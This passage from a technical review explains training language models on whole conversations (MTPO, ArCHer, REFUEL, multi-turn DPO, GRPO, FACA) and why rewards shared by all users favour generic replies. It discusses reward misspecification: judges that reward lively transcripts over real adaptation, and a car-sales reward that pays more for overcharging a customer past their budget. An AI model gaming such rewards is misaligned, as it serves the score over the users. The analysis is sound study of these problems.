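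The other explanation is that a single-turn label compares only replies within the same dialogue, so it cannot show that a different opening would have been better. MTPO avoids this limit by starting its comparisons from the opening prompt.

The multi-turn policies also trained on whole lessons with the same simulated student used in the tests, while the policies trained on single replies did not. Some of the multi-turn advantage may come from having trained with that student, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

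Learning directly from preferences was not an advantage in itself, either. Single-turn RLHF beat Nash-MD 62.8 per cent of the time with reward labels and 56.8 per cent with value labels. The researchers think both learned models were inaccurate because it is so hard to judge how one reply affects a whole lesson. They believe Nash-MD did worse because it moved towards the equilibrium of an inaccurate preference model, while RLHF stayed closer to the reference policy.

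### Selling cars

Car Dealer comes from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of benchmarks for multi-turn reinforcement learning. A 770-million-parameter model plays a dealer who tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. If there is a sale, Flan-T5 extracts the price from the conversation. The experimenters can therefore train one policy on the price and another on preferences, and compare what they earn. They computed the preferences from the prices with the Bradley–Terry formula.

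| What the policy learned from | Algorithm | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| The price itself | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| Exact preferences, computed during training | MTPO | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| A reward model trained on preference data | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |
| A preference model trained on preference data | MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

Each average covers five training runs and has a 95 per cent confidence interval. The averages are probably in thousands of dollars, since customers in the sample dialogues of *LMRL Gym* discuss car prices of 70,000 to 90,000 dollars.

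The first two rows show that MTPO lost little by learning from comparisons, even though a comparison carries less information than a price. With exact preferences, it earned about 98 per cent as much as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The gap between the last two rows is more surprising. The preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula by construction, so the assumption behind RLHF was true. Multi-turn RLHF is also trained directly for a high average score, yet MTPO, which is trained to win comparisons, earned 5.4 more per car. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model, perhaps because its target does not depend on which policy supplied the data. But MTPO also earned more with a learned preference model than with the exact preferences that the model was meant to imitate, and the reason is not obvious. Small gaps in this table may come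 from details of training.

The Car Dealer task in *LMRL Gym* rewards the seller for a higher sale price. In one sample dialogue, a customer who says their limit is 70,000 dollars ends up paying 75,000. That conversation gets a higher reward than one that respects the budget, and credit assignment works just as well for raising the price as for helping the customer.

### What the judge looked for

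The prompt for judging Education Dialogue tells Gemini it is an expert at assessing teachers and gives it two finished lessons. It describes a good interaction as one where the teacher explains the material clearly and with enthusiasm and gets the students to ask questions and take part, and where the students feel free to say when something is unclear, contribute their own thoughts and disagree politely. Gemini answers with the number of the better lesson.

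This prompt gives the judge the two transcripts but not the student's assigned learning style, which was in the prompt that generated the lessons. None of the listed criteria mentions fitting the lesson to the student either. The judge therefore estimates P(x over x'), the chance that lesson x is better than lesson x' in general. Judging personalisation would require estimating P(x over x' | u), the chance that x is better for a student with learning style u.

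None of the criteria concerns learning either. The prompt introduces them as elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", which could mean that Gemini should ignore understanding or that it should consider it along with the rest. The criteria also omit accuracy. In one of the sample lessons that the researchers published, a teacher names "Ottoman Russia" as one of the Central Powers in the First World War, and no criterion explicitly penalises the mistake.

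Adapting to the student can still earn a reward through what the student writes. In another sample lesson, a student finds the solar system boring and asks for something more hands-on. The teacher proposes building a scale model, and the student calls it fun. In a lesson on foreshadowing, the student asks to act out a scene, and the teacher dismisses this as a waste of time. A judge can prefer the first lesson without knowing either student's assigned style, because both students say what they want and the first one's enthusiasm shows that the teacher's choice worked. MTPO can then credit the earlier reply that took up the request.

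The teacher is therefore rewarded for adapting only as far as the adaptation shows in the transcript. Some of the students may have been set to adapt to whatever method the teacher uses. If such a student cooperates politely and never mentions a preference, a badly matched lesson looks much like a well-matched one, and the teacher loses little reward by never learning what the student prefers. Asking how the student likes to learn may increase the reward because it invites participation, whether or not the teacher uses the answer.

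For some students, the criteria may work against adaptation. Active participation suits students who like discussion, but the list of styles also includes lectures. In a sample lesson on Machu Picchu, the student asks for just the facts and later for the notes for the test. A teacher who complied would produce a dry transcript with few questions and no insights from the student, and might well score lower than one who ignored the requests and kept drawing the student into discussion.

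How often this happened is unknown, because the win rates pool students of all four styles. A teacher could achieve these win rates by finding out how each student learns, or just by being cheerful and asking everyone plenty of questions. Wan, Wu and colleagues, including Shani, later stated in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) that optimising such a reward, which does not depend on the user, hurts personalisation. A later section covers their tests.

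This problem does not invalidate the comparison between algorithms, because the single-turn prompt used the same criteria. MTPO was better than the other algorithms at producing lessons that this judge preferred.

### A proof of concept and its later uses

Shani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and list the small models and the prompted environment as limitations. They used no human raters, arguing that because Gemini supplied the training preferences, agreement with Gemini is the right measure of success and human judgements would be only a proxy for it. That is reasonable for a test of an algorithm, but it doesn't show how well MTPO would work with labels from people, who disagree with each other and get tired, or whether real students would like these lessons or learn from them.

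Gemini also wrote the original lessons, labelled the training pairs and judged the final results, so any bias it has would be treated as quality at every stage. Flan-T5 produced a similar ranking, which is some reassurance, though a prompted language model may share some of Gemini's biases. A later section takes up the separate problem of whether simulated students behave like real ones. Training was slow even at this scale. At the reported speed of about 0.1 steps per second, one run of 50,000 steps takes nearly six days.

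The researchers released the data and prompts. Wan and colleagues later reused the simulated student and the reward model to test personalisation, with multi-turn RLHF as their baseline. They describe both as Gemma models with 2 billion parameters, so their set-up differs from the T5 experiments.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, kept only the teacher's opening lines from the original dialogues, which they count as 8,000 on 77 topics, and discarded the original preference labels. A newer model wrote the students' replies, with a hidden preference for either direct instruction or interactive guidance. The judge received that preference along with the two lessons, so it could assess whether a lesson suited the student. A separate model checked the teacher's statements for factual errors.

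Wu and colleagues, whose algorithm OMPO is an alternative to MTPO, ran their conversation tests on a different dataset, MT-bench-101, and used PairRM, a small ranking model, as the judge. None of these projects repeats the 2024 comparisons, so the only evidence for the win rates is still the original team's runs.

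## What other ways are there to train a model on whole conversations?

MTPO uses its critic's forecasts of the final judgement to assign credit to each reply. Some other methods replay part of a conversation to see what a reply changed, while others give every reply the same credit and rely on many conversations to average out the errors. The methods also differ in whether the reward reflects anything about the individual user. If it doesn't, even perfect credit assignment will not fit the conversation to that user.

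### A critic that learns from old conversations

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, published a method with a critic a few months before MTPO. Both critics value whole replies, but MTPO needs new conversations from the current policy for each update, while ArCHer stores old ones and uses them again. Its critic learns by making its forecasts at neighbouring turns agree:

Q(x_h, y) ≈ reward at this turn + γ · V(x_(h+1)).

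Here x_(h+1) is the dialogue after the user has answered reply y, V is again the average Q over the current policy's replies, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose asking which football the user means leads to a dialogue with a V of 0.65. If there is no reward yet and γ is 0.95, the target for the question's Q is about 0.62. Repeating this step passes the final result back through the conversation, one turn at a time. An old exchange remains useful because the step needs only the reply and the user's answer from it, and the current policy supplies the next replies for calculating V.

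A second algorithm trains the policy token by token within each reply, using Q − V where single-turn RLHF would use the reward model's score. The critic's task is easier when it values whole replies instead of single tokens, because a few turns can contain hundreds of tokens. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a critic that values single tokens has a worst-case error γ√L times as large, where γ is the discount factor and L is the maximum reply length. For replies of up to 64 tokens and a γ of 0.95, that factor is 7.6.

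ArCHer was tested on text games and a simulated shopping site, mostly with GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, the policy had to find a hidden word from a list of 157 and lost a point at each turn until it did. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to raise the average score just above −17, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, needed more than 100,000. When ArCHer trained only on stored games, its results depended heavily on the variant. The best scored −14.1, against −15.4 for imitating the most successful games, and the worst scored −20, the score for never finding the word.

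The hidden word resembles a user's unstated need because the policy has to ask about it to score well. But the word is a fact a program can check, and the reward includes no preference about how the conversation should go.

### Playing the conversation forward

A critic adds a second large network, which takes memory and can make training unstable. The alternative is to let the conversation continue from a reply and see how it ends. Zhang and colleagues did this for one exchange when they labelled clarifying questions. Their reward depends on the individual, because each simulated user has a particular target answer. The method needs a list of acceptable answers for every question, which exists for short factual questions but not for most conversations. The researchers trained a separate user simulator for labelling and kept GPT-4 as the simulator for the tests, so that the policy could not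 simply adapt to the simulator used to test it.

*CollabLLM* (2025) extended the idea to longer conversations, scoring a reply by the average result of several simulated continuations.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, built a full training algorithm, REFUEL, on such continuations. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, then writes two different replies and continues the conversation from each to the end. A reward model scores the two finished conversations. Since they were identical up to that turn, the difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in the replies' Q-values. The estimate from a single pair is noisy, because the user may respond differently each time, but the noise averages out over many pairs.

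REFUEL's update resembles MTPO's: the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(ηQ). If one takes logarithms and subtracts the equation for y' from the one for y, the normalising constant cancels:

(1/η) · [ln(π_new(y)/π(y)) − ln(π_new(y')/π(y'))] = Q(y) − Q(y').

Training minimises the squared gap between the left-hand side and the observed difference in scores, so the policy's own probabilities serve as a critic. If conversations with the clarifying question score 0.3 higher on average and η is 1, the probability of asking it rises from 0.20 to about 0.25, as in the MTPO example.

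REFUEL generates new conversations in every round, so its comparisons reflect the current policy, unlike the single-turn-value labels in Education Dialogue. This also trains the policy to continue its own dialogues. Gao and colleagues use the term *covariate shift* for the mismatch that arises when a policy trains on another model's dialogues and then has to continue its own.

The main test used prompts for reasoning tasks and conversations of up to five turns. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, and ArmoRM, a ready-made reward model, supplied the scores. GPT-4 then compared 500 conversations from each trained policy with conversations from the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives the win rates as percentages. The middle three rows are for policies trained with REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL builds on.

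| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Last reply only, in the policy's own dialogues | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Replies at any turn, in stored dialogues | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Last reply only, in stored dialogues | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without this training | 70.4 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on the policy's own dialogues clearly helped in the later turns. The benefit of also training the earlier replies is less certain, because the first two rows differ by less than one point at turn 5 and sampling error is about four points either way. Gao and colleagues stress that their 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter one in long dialogues. It did at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model won more often over all five turns. They left out PPO-based methods such as that of Shani and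 colleagues because of the computation they require, so these results do not show whether REFUEL is better than MTPO.

In another test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model wrote. REFUEL again had the highest win rates, but a policy cannot learn the value of asking a question if the user never answers it. In both tests, the reward model scored the transcript by one general standard and had no separate information about the user.

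### Raising one conversation and lowering another

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for single replies, needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It treats the change in a reply's probability since the start of training as that reply's score, and adjusts the policy until these scores predict the recorded preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula. For a whole conversation, the scores of the model's replies add up:

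score = β · Σ_h log [π(y_h | x_h) / μ(y_h | x_h)].

The user's messages drop out of this sum, as they did from the KL penalty. If a developer instead applied the ordinary DPO loss to the entire transcript, and preferred conversations often ended with the user saying thank you, the model could reduce the loss by predicting thanks better, without improving its own replies. Developers therefore *mask* the user's words, keeping them as context but excluding them from the loss. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, by Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), points out that earlier projects had treated messages from outside the model as the model's own text. *FinTrace* (2026) applies a mask to the data that financial tools return to a model.

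Masking does not remove the effect of luck in the user's answers. Xiong and colleagues show that a finished conversation's reward equals the sum above, plus a constant that depends on the prompt, plus a luck term. At each turn, the luck term measures how much better or worse the model's prospects are after the user's actual answer than after an average one. If the model asks a vague question and one user happens to supply every detail it needs, the masked loss credits the model's replies with that user's helpfulness.

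With a code interpreter, the luck term is zero because the same code always gives the same result. Xiong and colleagues warn that when the model interacts with a person or another language model, the term is not zero, so the masked loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy. Correcting this would require estimates of a dialogue's value before and after each answer, and therefore a critic. They left this to future research and tested the method without users, on mathematics problems with a code interpreter, using the correctness of the final answer as feedback. The accuracy of a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters rose from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on school-level problems and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on harder ones.

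DPO also treats all of a conversation's replies as good or bad together. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that training may therefore penalise correct turns in a losing conversation. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, by Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), gives more weight to early replies and adjusts for length. With five replies and a discount factor of 0.9, the last reply gets about a sixth of the first one's weight. The method was tested on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. *SDPO* (2025) reports that the method's derivation mistakenly counts the discount factor twice. *SDPO* was designed for social dialogue and compares only a segment of each conversation, which it locates by finding an erroneous turn.

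Pairs that share part of a conversation also narrow down which turns deserve credit for the outcome. *Playpen* (2025), which trains models on dialogue games, built about 10,000 pairs from whole dialogues with the same starting point. It built about 86,000 by matching a successful turn with an unsuccessful alternative after the same history.

Whether DPO learns anything personal depends on who or what chooses the better conversation in each pair. If the choice were left to a judge who doesn't know the user, DPO would train the model to satisfy the judge. *TO-GATE* (2025) uses DPO to train a model to ask sequences of clarifying questions that elicit a person's preferences. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents on pairs that reflect a particular attitude to privacy, and gives extra weight to the steps where that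 attitude matters.

### Comparing four attempts at one task

Much of the 2026 work on conversations uses *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each finished conversation i receives a reward R_i. The advantage is

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

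The algorithm applies the advantage A_i to every token the model wrote in conversation i and masks the user's tokens. It uses the group average instead of a critic's prediction. Baldo and colleagues' counselling run, described earlier, used the same kind of credit assignment.

Suppose a simulated user wants to know when the soccer season starts. The reward is 1 if the conversation ends with the right date and 0 otherwise.

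| Conversation | Reward | Advantage of every reply |
|---|---|---|
| A: asks which sport, then gives the right date | 1 | +1 |
| B: asks which sport, then gives last year's date | 0 | −1 |
| C: assumes American football, is corrected, then gives the right date | 1 | +1 |
| D: assumes American football, is corrected, then gives last year's date | 0 | −1 |

The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a success gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. The good question in B gets the same penalty as the wrong date that followed it, and the bad guess in C gets full credit. Asking and guessing score equally in this group. However, all four conversations have the same user goal, so none scores higher merely because its user wanted something easier.

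Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. If only A had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58. If all four had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would have been zero. Groups often have identical rewards like this. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs in which 39 per cent of groups did with an 8-billion-parameter model and 31 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one.

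GRPO needs only one score per conversation, which can come from a judge, a reward model or a program. Zhao and colleagues used the τ-bench family of customer-service tests, in which a program checks whether the database ends in the right state for that customer's request. The reward therefore depends on what the customer wanted done, but not on whether they preferred short answers or disliked being questioned.

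### Credit from the user's next message

Zhao and colleagues observe that the user's next message is also evidence about what the model has just done. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), divides a conversation into the stretches between user messages. Each stretch scores +1 if the user then supplies a requested fact, confirms a proposal or ends the conversation satisfied. It scores −1 if the user asks for an explanation, objects or changes their mind, and 0 if the reply is vague or unusable. FACA normalises these scores across the group at the same point in the conversation, multiplies them by 0.5 and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

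In the soccer example, users in A and B answer the model's question, and users in C and D object to its assumption.

| Conversation | From the outcome | From the user's reaction | Total for the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (asks) | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| B (asks) | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C (guesses) | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| D (guesses) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Asking now averages +0.5 and guessing −0.5, so this one group already favours asking. The outcome still has more weight, and the total for the question in B is still negative.

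Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on airline and retail tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the customer. They ran both FACA and ordinary GRPO three times at each size. Across nine τ-bench test domains, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7 to 40.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 42.5 to 52.7 per cent for the larger one. Most of the larger model's gain came from two telecom domains, where success rose from 26.3 to 83.6 per cent and from 50.6 to 82.7 per cent. Its average over the other seven domains rose only from 43.7 to 44.0 per cent.

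The researchers suggest that telecom benefits because the customer operates the phone and reports what happened, so their next message often shows whether an instruction worked. When the work is done in a database, the customer may not notice a mistake. Further runs with the smaller model support the idea that the content and timing of reactions matter. The smaller model averaged 39.4 per cent with correctly matched reactions, 33.9 when each reaction was shifted by one stretch, 32.7 when the signs were random and 34.7 with no reactions. Each figure comes from a single run.

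In FACA, the simulator labels the intention behind each message it writes, and the training program takes the customer's reaction from that label rather than from the words. The model receives only the message. Real users supply no such label. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme can reward unnecessary questions and penalise a correct refusal if the customer objects. The reactions come from an individual user, but everyone's are scored on the same scale, so a question earns +1 whether the customer welcomes it or answers it with irritation.

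In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use more of what the simulated user produces. They trained a simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had reported their reasons for writing and their reactions to the assistant. After each reply from the model, the simulator writes a private thought and then its next message. Another component of the training system, the coach, turns both into a note on how the model could have served the user better. A copy of the model given this note then rescores the original reply token by token, and these scores guide training. The deployed model does not receive the notes.

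This added guidance improved average performance across eight environments with each of nine simulated users not used in training. Unlike FACA's fixed scale, the notes can show that a particular user found a question tiresome. The task reward still measures whether the model completed the task, and the thoughts come from a simulator. A later section covers experiments with human participants that compare single-turn and multi-turn training.

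## Why does a reward shared by all users favour generic conversations?

A model trained on whole conversations may treat all users alike because its reward doesn't favour adapting to each one. In that case, better training only makes the model more reliably generic, and the developer has to change the reward. Alternatively, the reward may favour adapting to the user, but training fails to find a policy that does so. The developer then needs a better training method.

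### Two kinds of student and one question

Suppose 70 per cent of a teaching model's students learn best from activities and 30 per cent from stories. A lesson that matches the student scores 1 and any other lesson scores 0. This is a user-conditioned reward, r(x | u), because the score of lesson x depends on the user type u. The model cannot tell at the start which kind of student it has. It can ask, and students answer truthfully, but the question takes time and lowers the score by 0.1.

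Now suppose a judge who knows nothing about the student gives every activity lesson 0.9 and every story lesson 0.8, perhaps because activities produce livelier transcripts. The table shows four teachers' average scores under each reward.

| Teacher | User-conditioned reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers activities | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Asks, then follows the answer | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Asks, then offers activities anyway | 0.60 | 0.80 |
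| Always tells stories | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The 0.77 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1. Under the shared reward, the best teacher never asks, and 30 per cent of its students never get a suitable lesson. Removing the 0.1 penalty for asking would not change which teacher is best, because asking and following the answer would still give a reward of only 0.87. Even a teacher that has already asked gets a higher reward by ignoring the answer.

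If the judge also gave a bonus of more than 0.1 for asking a question, the highest-scoring teacher would ask every student a question and then offer them all activities, whatever they answered. The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of personalisation.

The difference between the two rewards follows from the standard formula for the value of information. If the answer reveals the user type completely, then before subtracting the cost of the question,

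value of asking = average over u of [max over x of r(x | u)] − max over x of [average over u of r(x | u)].

The left-hand term is the teacher's reward if it can choose a lesson for each student, and the right-hand term is its reward if it must choose one lesson for all. With the user-conditioned reward, the difference is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, three times the reward lost by asking the question. If r does not depend on u, the two terms are equal, so knowing the answer does not increase the reward.

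A generic lesson can also be the right choice. Suppose the teacher can offer a mixed lesson, such as a story that the class acts out, which scores 0.8 with either kind of student. Asking first still scores higher, at 0.9, if the question takes 0.1 off the score. If it takes off 0.25, perhaps because the lesson is short or the student dislikes being questioned, asking scores 0.75 and the mixed lesson is better. Asking is also worse if nearly all students want the same thing. If 95 per cent preferred activities, always offering them would score 0.95 on average, more than the 0.9 from asking. So a generic conversation is evidence of a faulty reward only if asking would have scored higher.

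### The user as a hidden part of the state

Shani and colleagues treat a conversation as a decision process that includes no facts about the user beyond those in the dialogue. Wan and colleagues add a user type, u, which the language model cannot read and which they assume stays the same throughout the conversation. This makes the process a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard way to represent decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The full state consists of u and the dialogue so far, x_h, which the language model can read.

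The user type can affect this process in two ways. It can change how the user answers, since a student who likes stories responds differently to the offer of an experiment, and it can change the reward for the same conversation. The shared judge in the example removes only the effect on the reward.

Since the model cannot observe u, it works with a *belief* b_h(u), the probability it gives to each user type after reading the dialogue up to turn h. After the model's reply y and the user's answer, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

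b_(h+1)(u) ∝ P(x_(h+1) | x_h, y, u) · b_h(u).

Each type's new probability is its old probability times the chance that a user of that type would have answered this way, rescaled so that the probabilities of all types add up to one.

Suppose the teacher proposes an activity and the student replies, "I'm not sure." Suppose also that 20 per cent of students who prefer activities would reply this way, and 80 per cent of those who prefer stories. Multiplying each preference's initial probability by the chance of this reply gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for activities and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for stories. The probability that this student prefers stories therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.63.

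The model can then average the reward over its belief, which gives 0.63 for a story lesson, 0.37 for an activity lesson and 0.9 for a direct question, so the teacher should ask. If the student had reacted warmly instead, the probability of activities would have risen to about 0.90. An activity lesson would then earn as much reward as asking, so the teacher would have no reason to ask. The same calculation determines what to ask, when to infer and when to stop asking.

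In principle, multi-turn RLHF with a user-conditioned reward could produce a policy that behaves as if it tracked the user type, even if the language model never carries out this arithmetic explicitly. This is possible because, given the starting belief, the later belief depends only on the dialogue, which the policy already receives as input.

### Asking as part of the task

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, argues for building systems on this kind of uncertainty. Explaining the argument on the podcast TalkRL, Shah contrasted two designs. In *reward learning*, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. In *assistance*, a single system assumes that there is a true reward function, which the person knows and the system does not, and tries to maximise that reward while still learning about it.

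The main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and cannot be reached, and the robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so an assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A robot that has to settle the reward before it acts cannot form this plan, because the plan relies on an answer it will get only halfway through. The assistive robot asks because the answer will help it make the pie Alice wants, so it does not need a separate reward for asking.

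For the same reason, such a system would leave many questions unasked. A household robot that only tried to learn Alice's reward function might ask where she would hide if Martians landed. Her answer would reveal a preference, but the robot would almost certainly never use it. A system that learns and plans at the same time can ask only questions whose answers might change what it does. It can also learn without asking. If Alice begins to collect ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl.

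Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is the special case in which all communication happens first and all action comes afterwards. Ordinary RLHF looks much like this case, since developers finish the reward model before users talk to the chatbot. But Shah and colleagues distinguish how developers train a system from what the trained system does. Training on human feedback can produce a model that behaves like an assistant in their sense, provided that its reward depends on what the particular user wants. In the teaching example, the shared judge's reward doesn't depend on the particular student, so the model has nothing to find out about them.

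Shah credits the idea to earlier work on decision-theoretic assistance and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents *assistance games* as an alternative to RLHF. In these games, a user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that the assistant does not fully know at first.

Shah says that the paper works out what an optimal agent would do and leaves aside how to build one. More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues addressed learning in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). They study a repeated game in which the assistant sees the human's actions but not the hidden state that the human acts on. They measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight, and claim the first provably efficient algorithms for this setting.

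### What pooled comparisons measure

The teaching example assumed shared scores of 0.9 and 0.8. In practice, a reward model learns its scores from comparisons made by people who may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, mood and reading of the instructions. When users rate their own conversations, the user type is also hidden context unless the text reveals it.

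When preferences depend on hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks alternatives in exactly the order given by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An alternative's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to the alternatives in the data. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give every alternative its own score.

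When students compare the three lessons from the example, the 70 per cent who like activities rank them activities, mixed, stories, and the other 30 per cent rank them stories, mixed, activities. Activities win 70 per cent of their comparisons, the mixed lesson 50 per cent and stories 30 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks activities first, although the mixed lesson is worth more to the average student (0.8 against 0.7). Comparisons record which lesson a student preferred but not by how much, so a strong dislike counts no more than a slight one.

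The Borda count does not always match the majority's preference, because it depends on which other options are in the data. Suppose the data also include a lecture and a worksheet. Students who like activities rank these two at the bottom, while students who like stories rank them below the mixed lesson but above activities, which they still rank last.

| Lesson | Borda count with three lessons | Borda count with five lessons |
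|---|---|---|
| Activities | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Stories | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The mixed lesson is now first because every student prefers it to the two new lessons, although no student has changed their mind about how it compares with activities. (The counts leave out each alternative's comparison with itself, which does not affect the order.) Depending on the data, a shared reward can favour either the majority's first choice or a lesson that few students rank low, and neither is what the students who like stories want most.

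Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the rule may also have a reason to lie. In the five-lesson case, students who like activities could put activities back in first place by claiming to prefer the lecture and the worksheet to the mixed lesson and stories.

Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. For low-income users, the information may decide whether they can afford to go. Suppose it is worth 5 to the 20 per cent of users who need it and -0.1 to everyone else. The average benefit is 0.92, but 80 per cent of users prefer an answer without the information, so the model learns to leave it out.

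Hidden context does less harm when it behaves like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks alternatives by their average value if the variation between raters is independent across alternatives, has the same distribution for each, and meets a further mild condition. Carelessness may come close to this, but a taste for stories does not, because the students who score stories higher also score activities lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from such pooled comparisons can always recover the correct order of average values, even with unlimited data.

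Recovering the averages would still not personalise the conversations. It would help low-income students in the college example, because the chatbot would mention the grant to everybody. In the teaching example, it would put the mixed lesson first for every student. Fitting the lesson to the student requires a reward that depends on the user, and a later section covers ways to build one.

The researchers also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their *distributional preference learning* gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number, for example as a mean and a variance. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the model was not told which was which. Their measure of how much variation the text explains was 0.89 for the helpfulness half alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness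 half alone and 0.53 for the combined data. The lower value for the combined data was a sign of hidden context, but that context was the labelling rule, so the test does not show how well the method detects differences in personal taste.

Such a model could show a teacher that students disagree about activities, which is a good reason to ask them. The researchers used the spread of scores more cautiously, judging each reply by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model ranked the harmful reply higher 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.4 per cent for the cautious version of one distributional model. The same method would choose the mixed lesson, because activities score 0 with some students and the mixed lesson never scores below 0.8. This protects the minority from the worst outcome by making the lesson more generic.

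### Why a Nash policy does not adapt either

MTPO does not use Bradley–Terry scores, so the Borda result does not apply to it, but its preference model still pools the judges' preferences. In the five-lesson example, 70 per cent of students prefer activities to any of the other lessons. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the equilibrium policy offers activities every time. The lecture and the worksheet no longer affect the result, but the students who like stories are no better off.

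The cycle of preferences between teaching styles in the earlier explanation of MTPO could come from students who each have a consistent ranking. Suppose there are three equally common types:

- Ana's type ranks activities first, stories second and discussion third.
- Ben's type ranks stories first, discussion second and activities third.
- Cleo's type ranks discussion first, activities second and stories third.

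Two of the three types of student prefer activities to stories, two prefer stories to discussion, and two prefer discussion to activities. As before, the equilibrium is an even mixture of the three styles, so every student gets their favourite style a third of the time and their least favourite just as often.

A teacher that finds out each student's type and gives them their favourite style would beat the even mixture five times out of six if the student in the lesson were the judge, ignoring any drawback of asking. It would win the two thirds of the time that the mixture picked another style, and half of the remaining third. But a preference model that pools all three types scores Ana's activity lesson without using the fact that she prefers activities. On average, judges prefer activities to the mixture exactly half the time, as they do stories and discussion. The adapting teacher therefore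 scores 0.5, the same as the mixture, and loses if asking has any drawback.

Telling the judge who the student is would fix the cyclic case but not always the original one. Suppose 70 per cent of students prefer activities, and one teacher asks what they prefer while another always offers activities. Students who like activities get the same lesson from both, but asking first wastes some of their time. If they mind even slightly, the teacher that asks loses 70 per cent of the comparisons, although it earns 0.9 on average and the other earns 0.7. A judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for these scores would prefer the teacher that asks about 55 per cent of the time, because the difference of 0.1 for students who like activities hardly affects its choices, while the difference of 0.9 for the other students does. Whether MTPO learns to ask can therefore depend on how strongly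 judges react to small differences, even when they know what each student wants.

### What the transcript reveals about the user

The shared judge in the example scored the lesson and ignored the student's replies, whereas a real judge reads both. It can then reward adaptation without being given the student's assigned style, as in the solar system lesson from Education Dialogue. A shared reward may therefore need no input for the user type, because in the decision process above the user type affects the user's answers, which affect the score.

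This is a serious objection, and the teaching example can show how far it applies. The shared scores stay at 0.9 for activities and 0.8 for stories, but an activity lesson now scores 0 if the student is visibly unhappy with it. If s is the share of story-loving students who show their unhappiness when they get activities, always offering activities earns 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9 × s, while asking and following the answer still earns 0.77.

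| Share of mismatched students who show it | Always activities | Ask and follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 48% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The shared reward favours asking if at least about half of the mismatched students complain and the judge gives complaints this much weight. Conversation-level feedback can therefore support personalisation.

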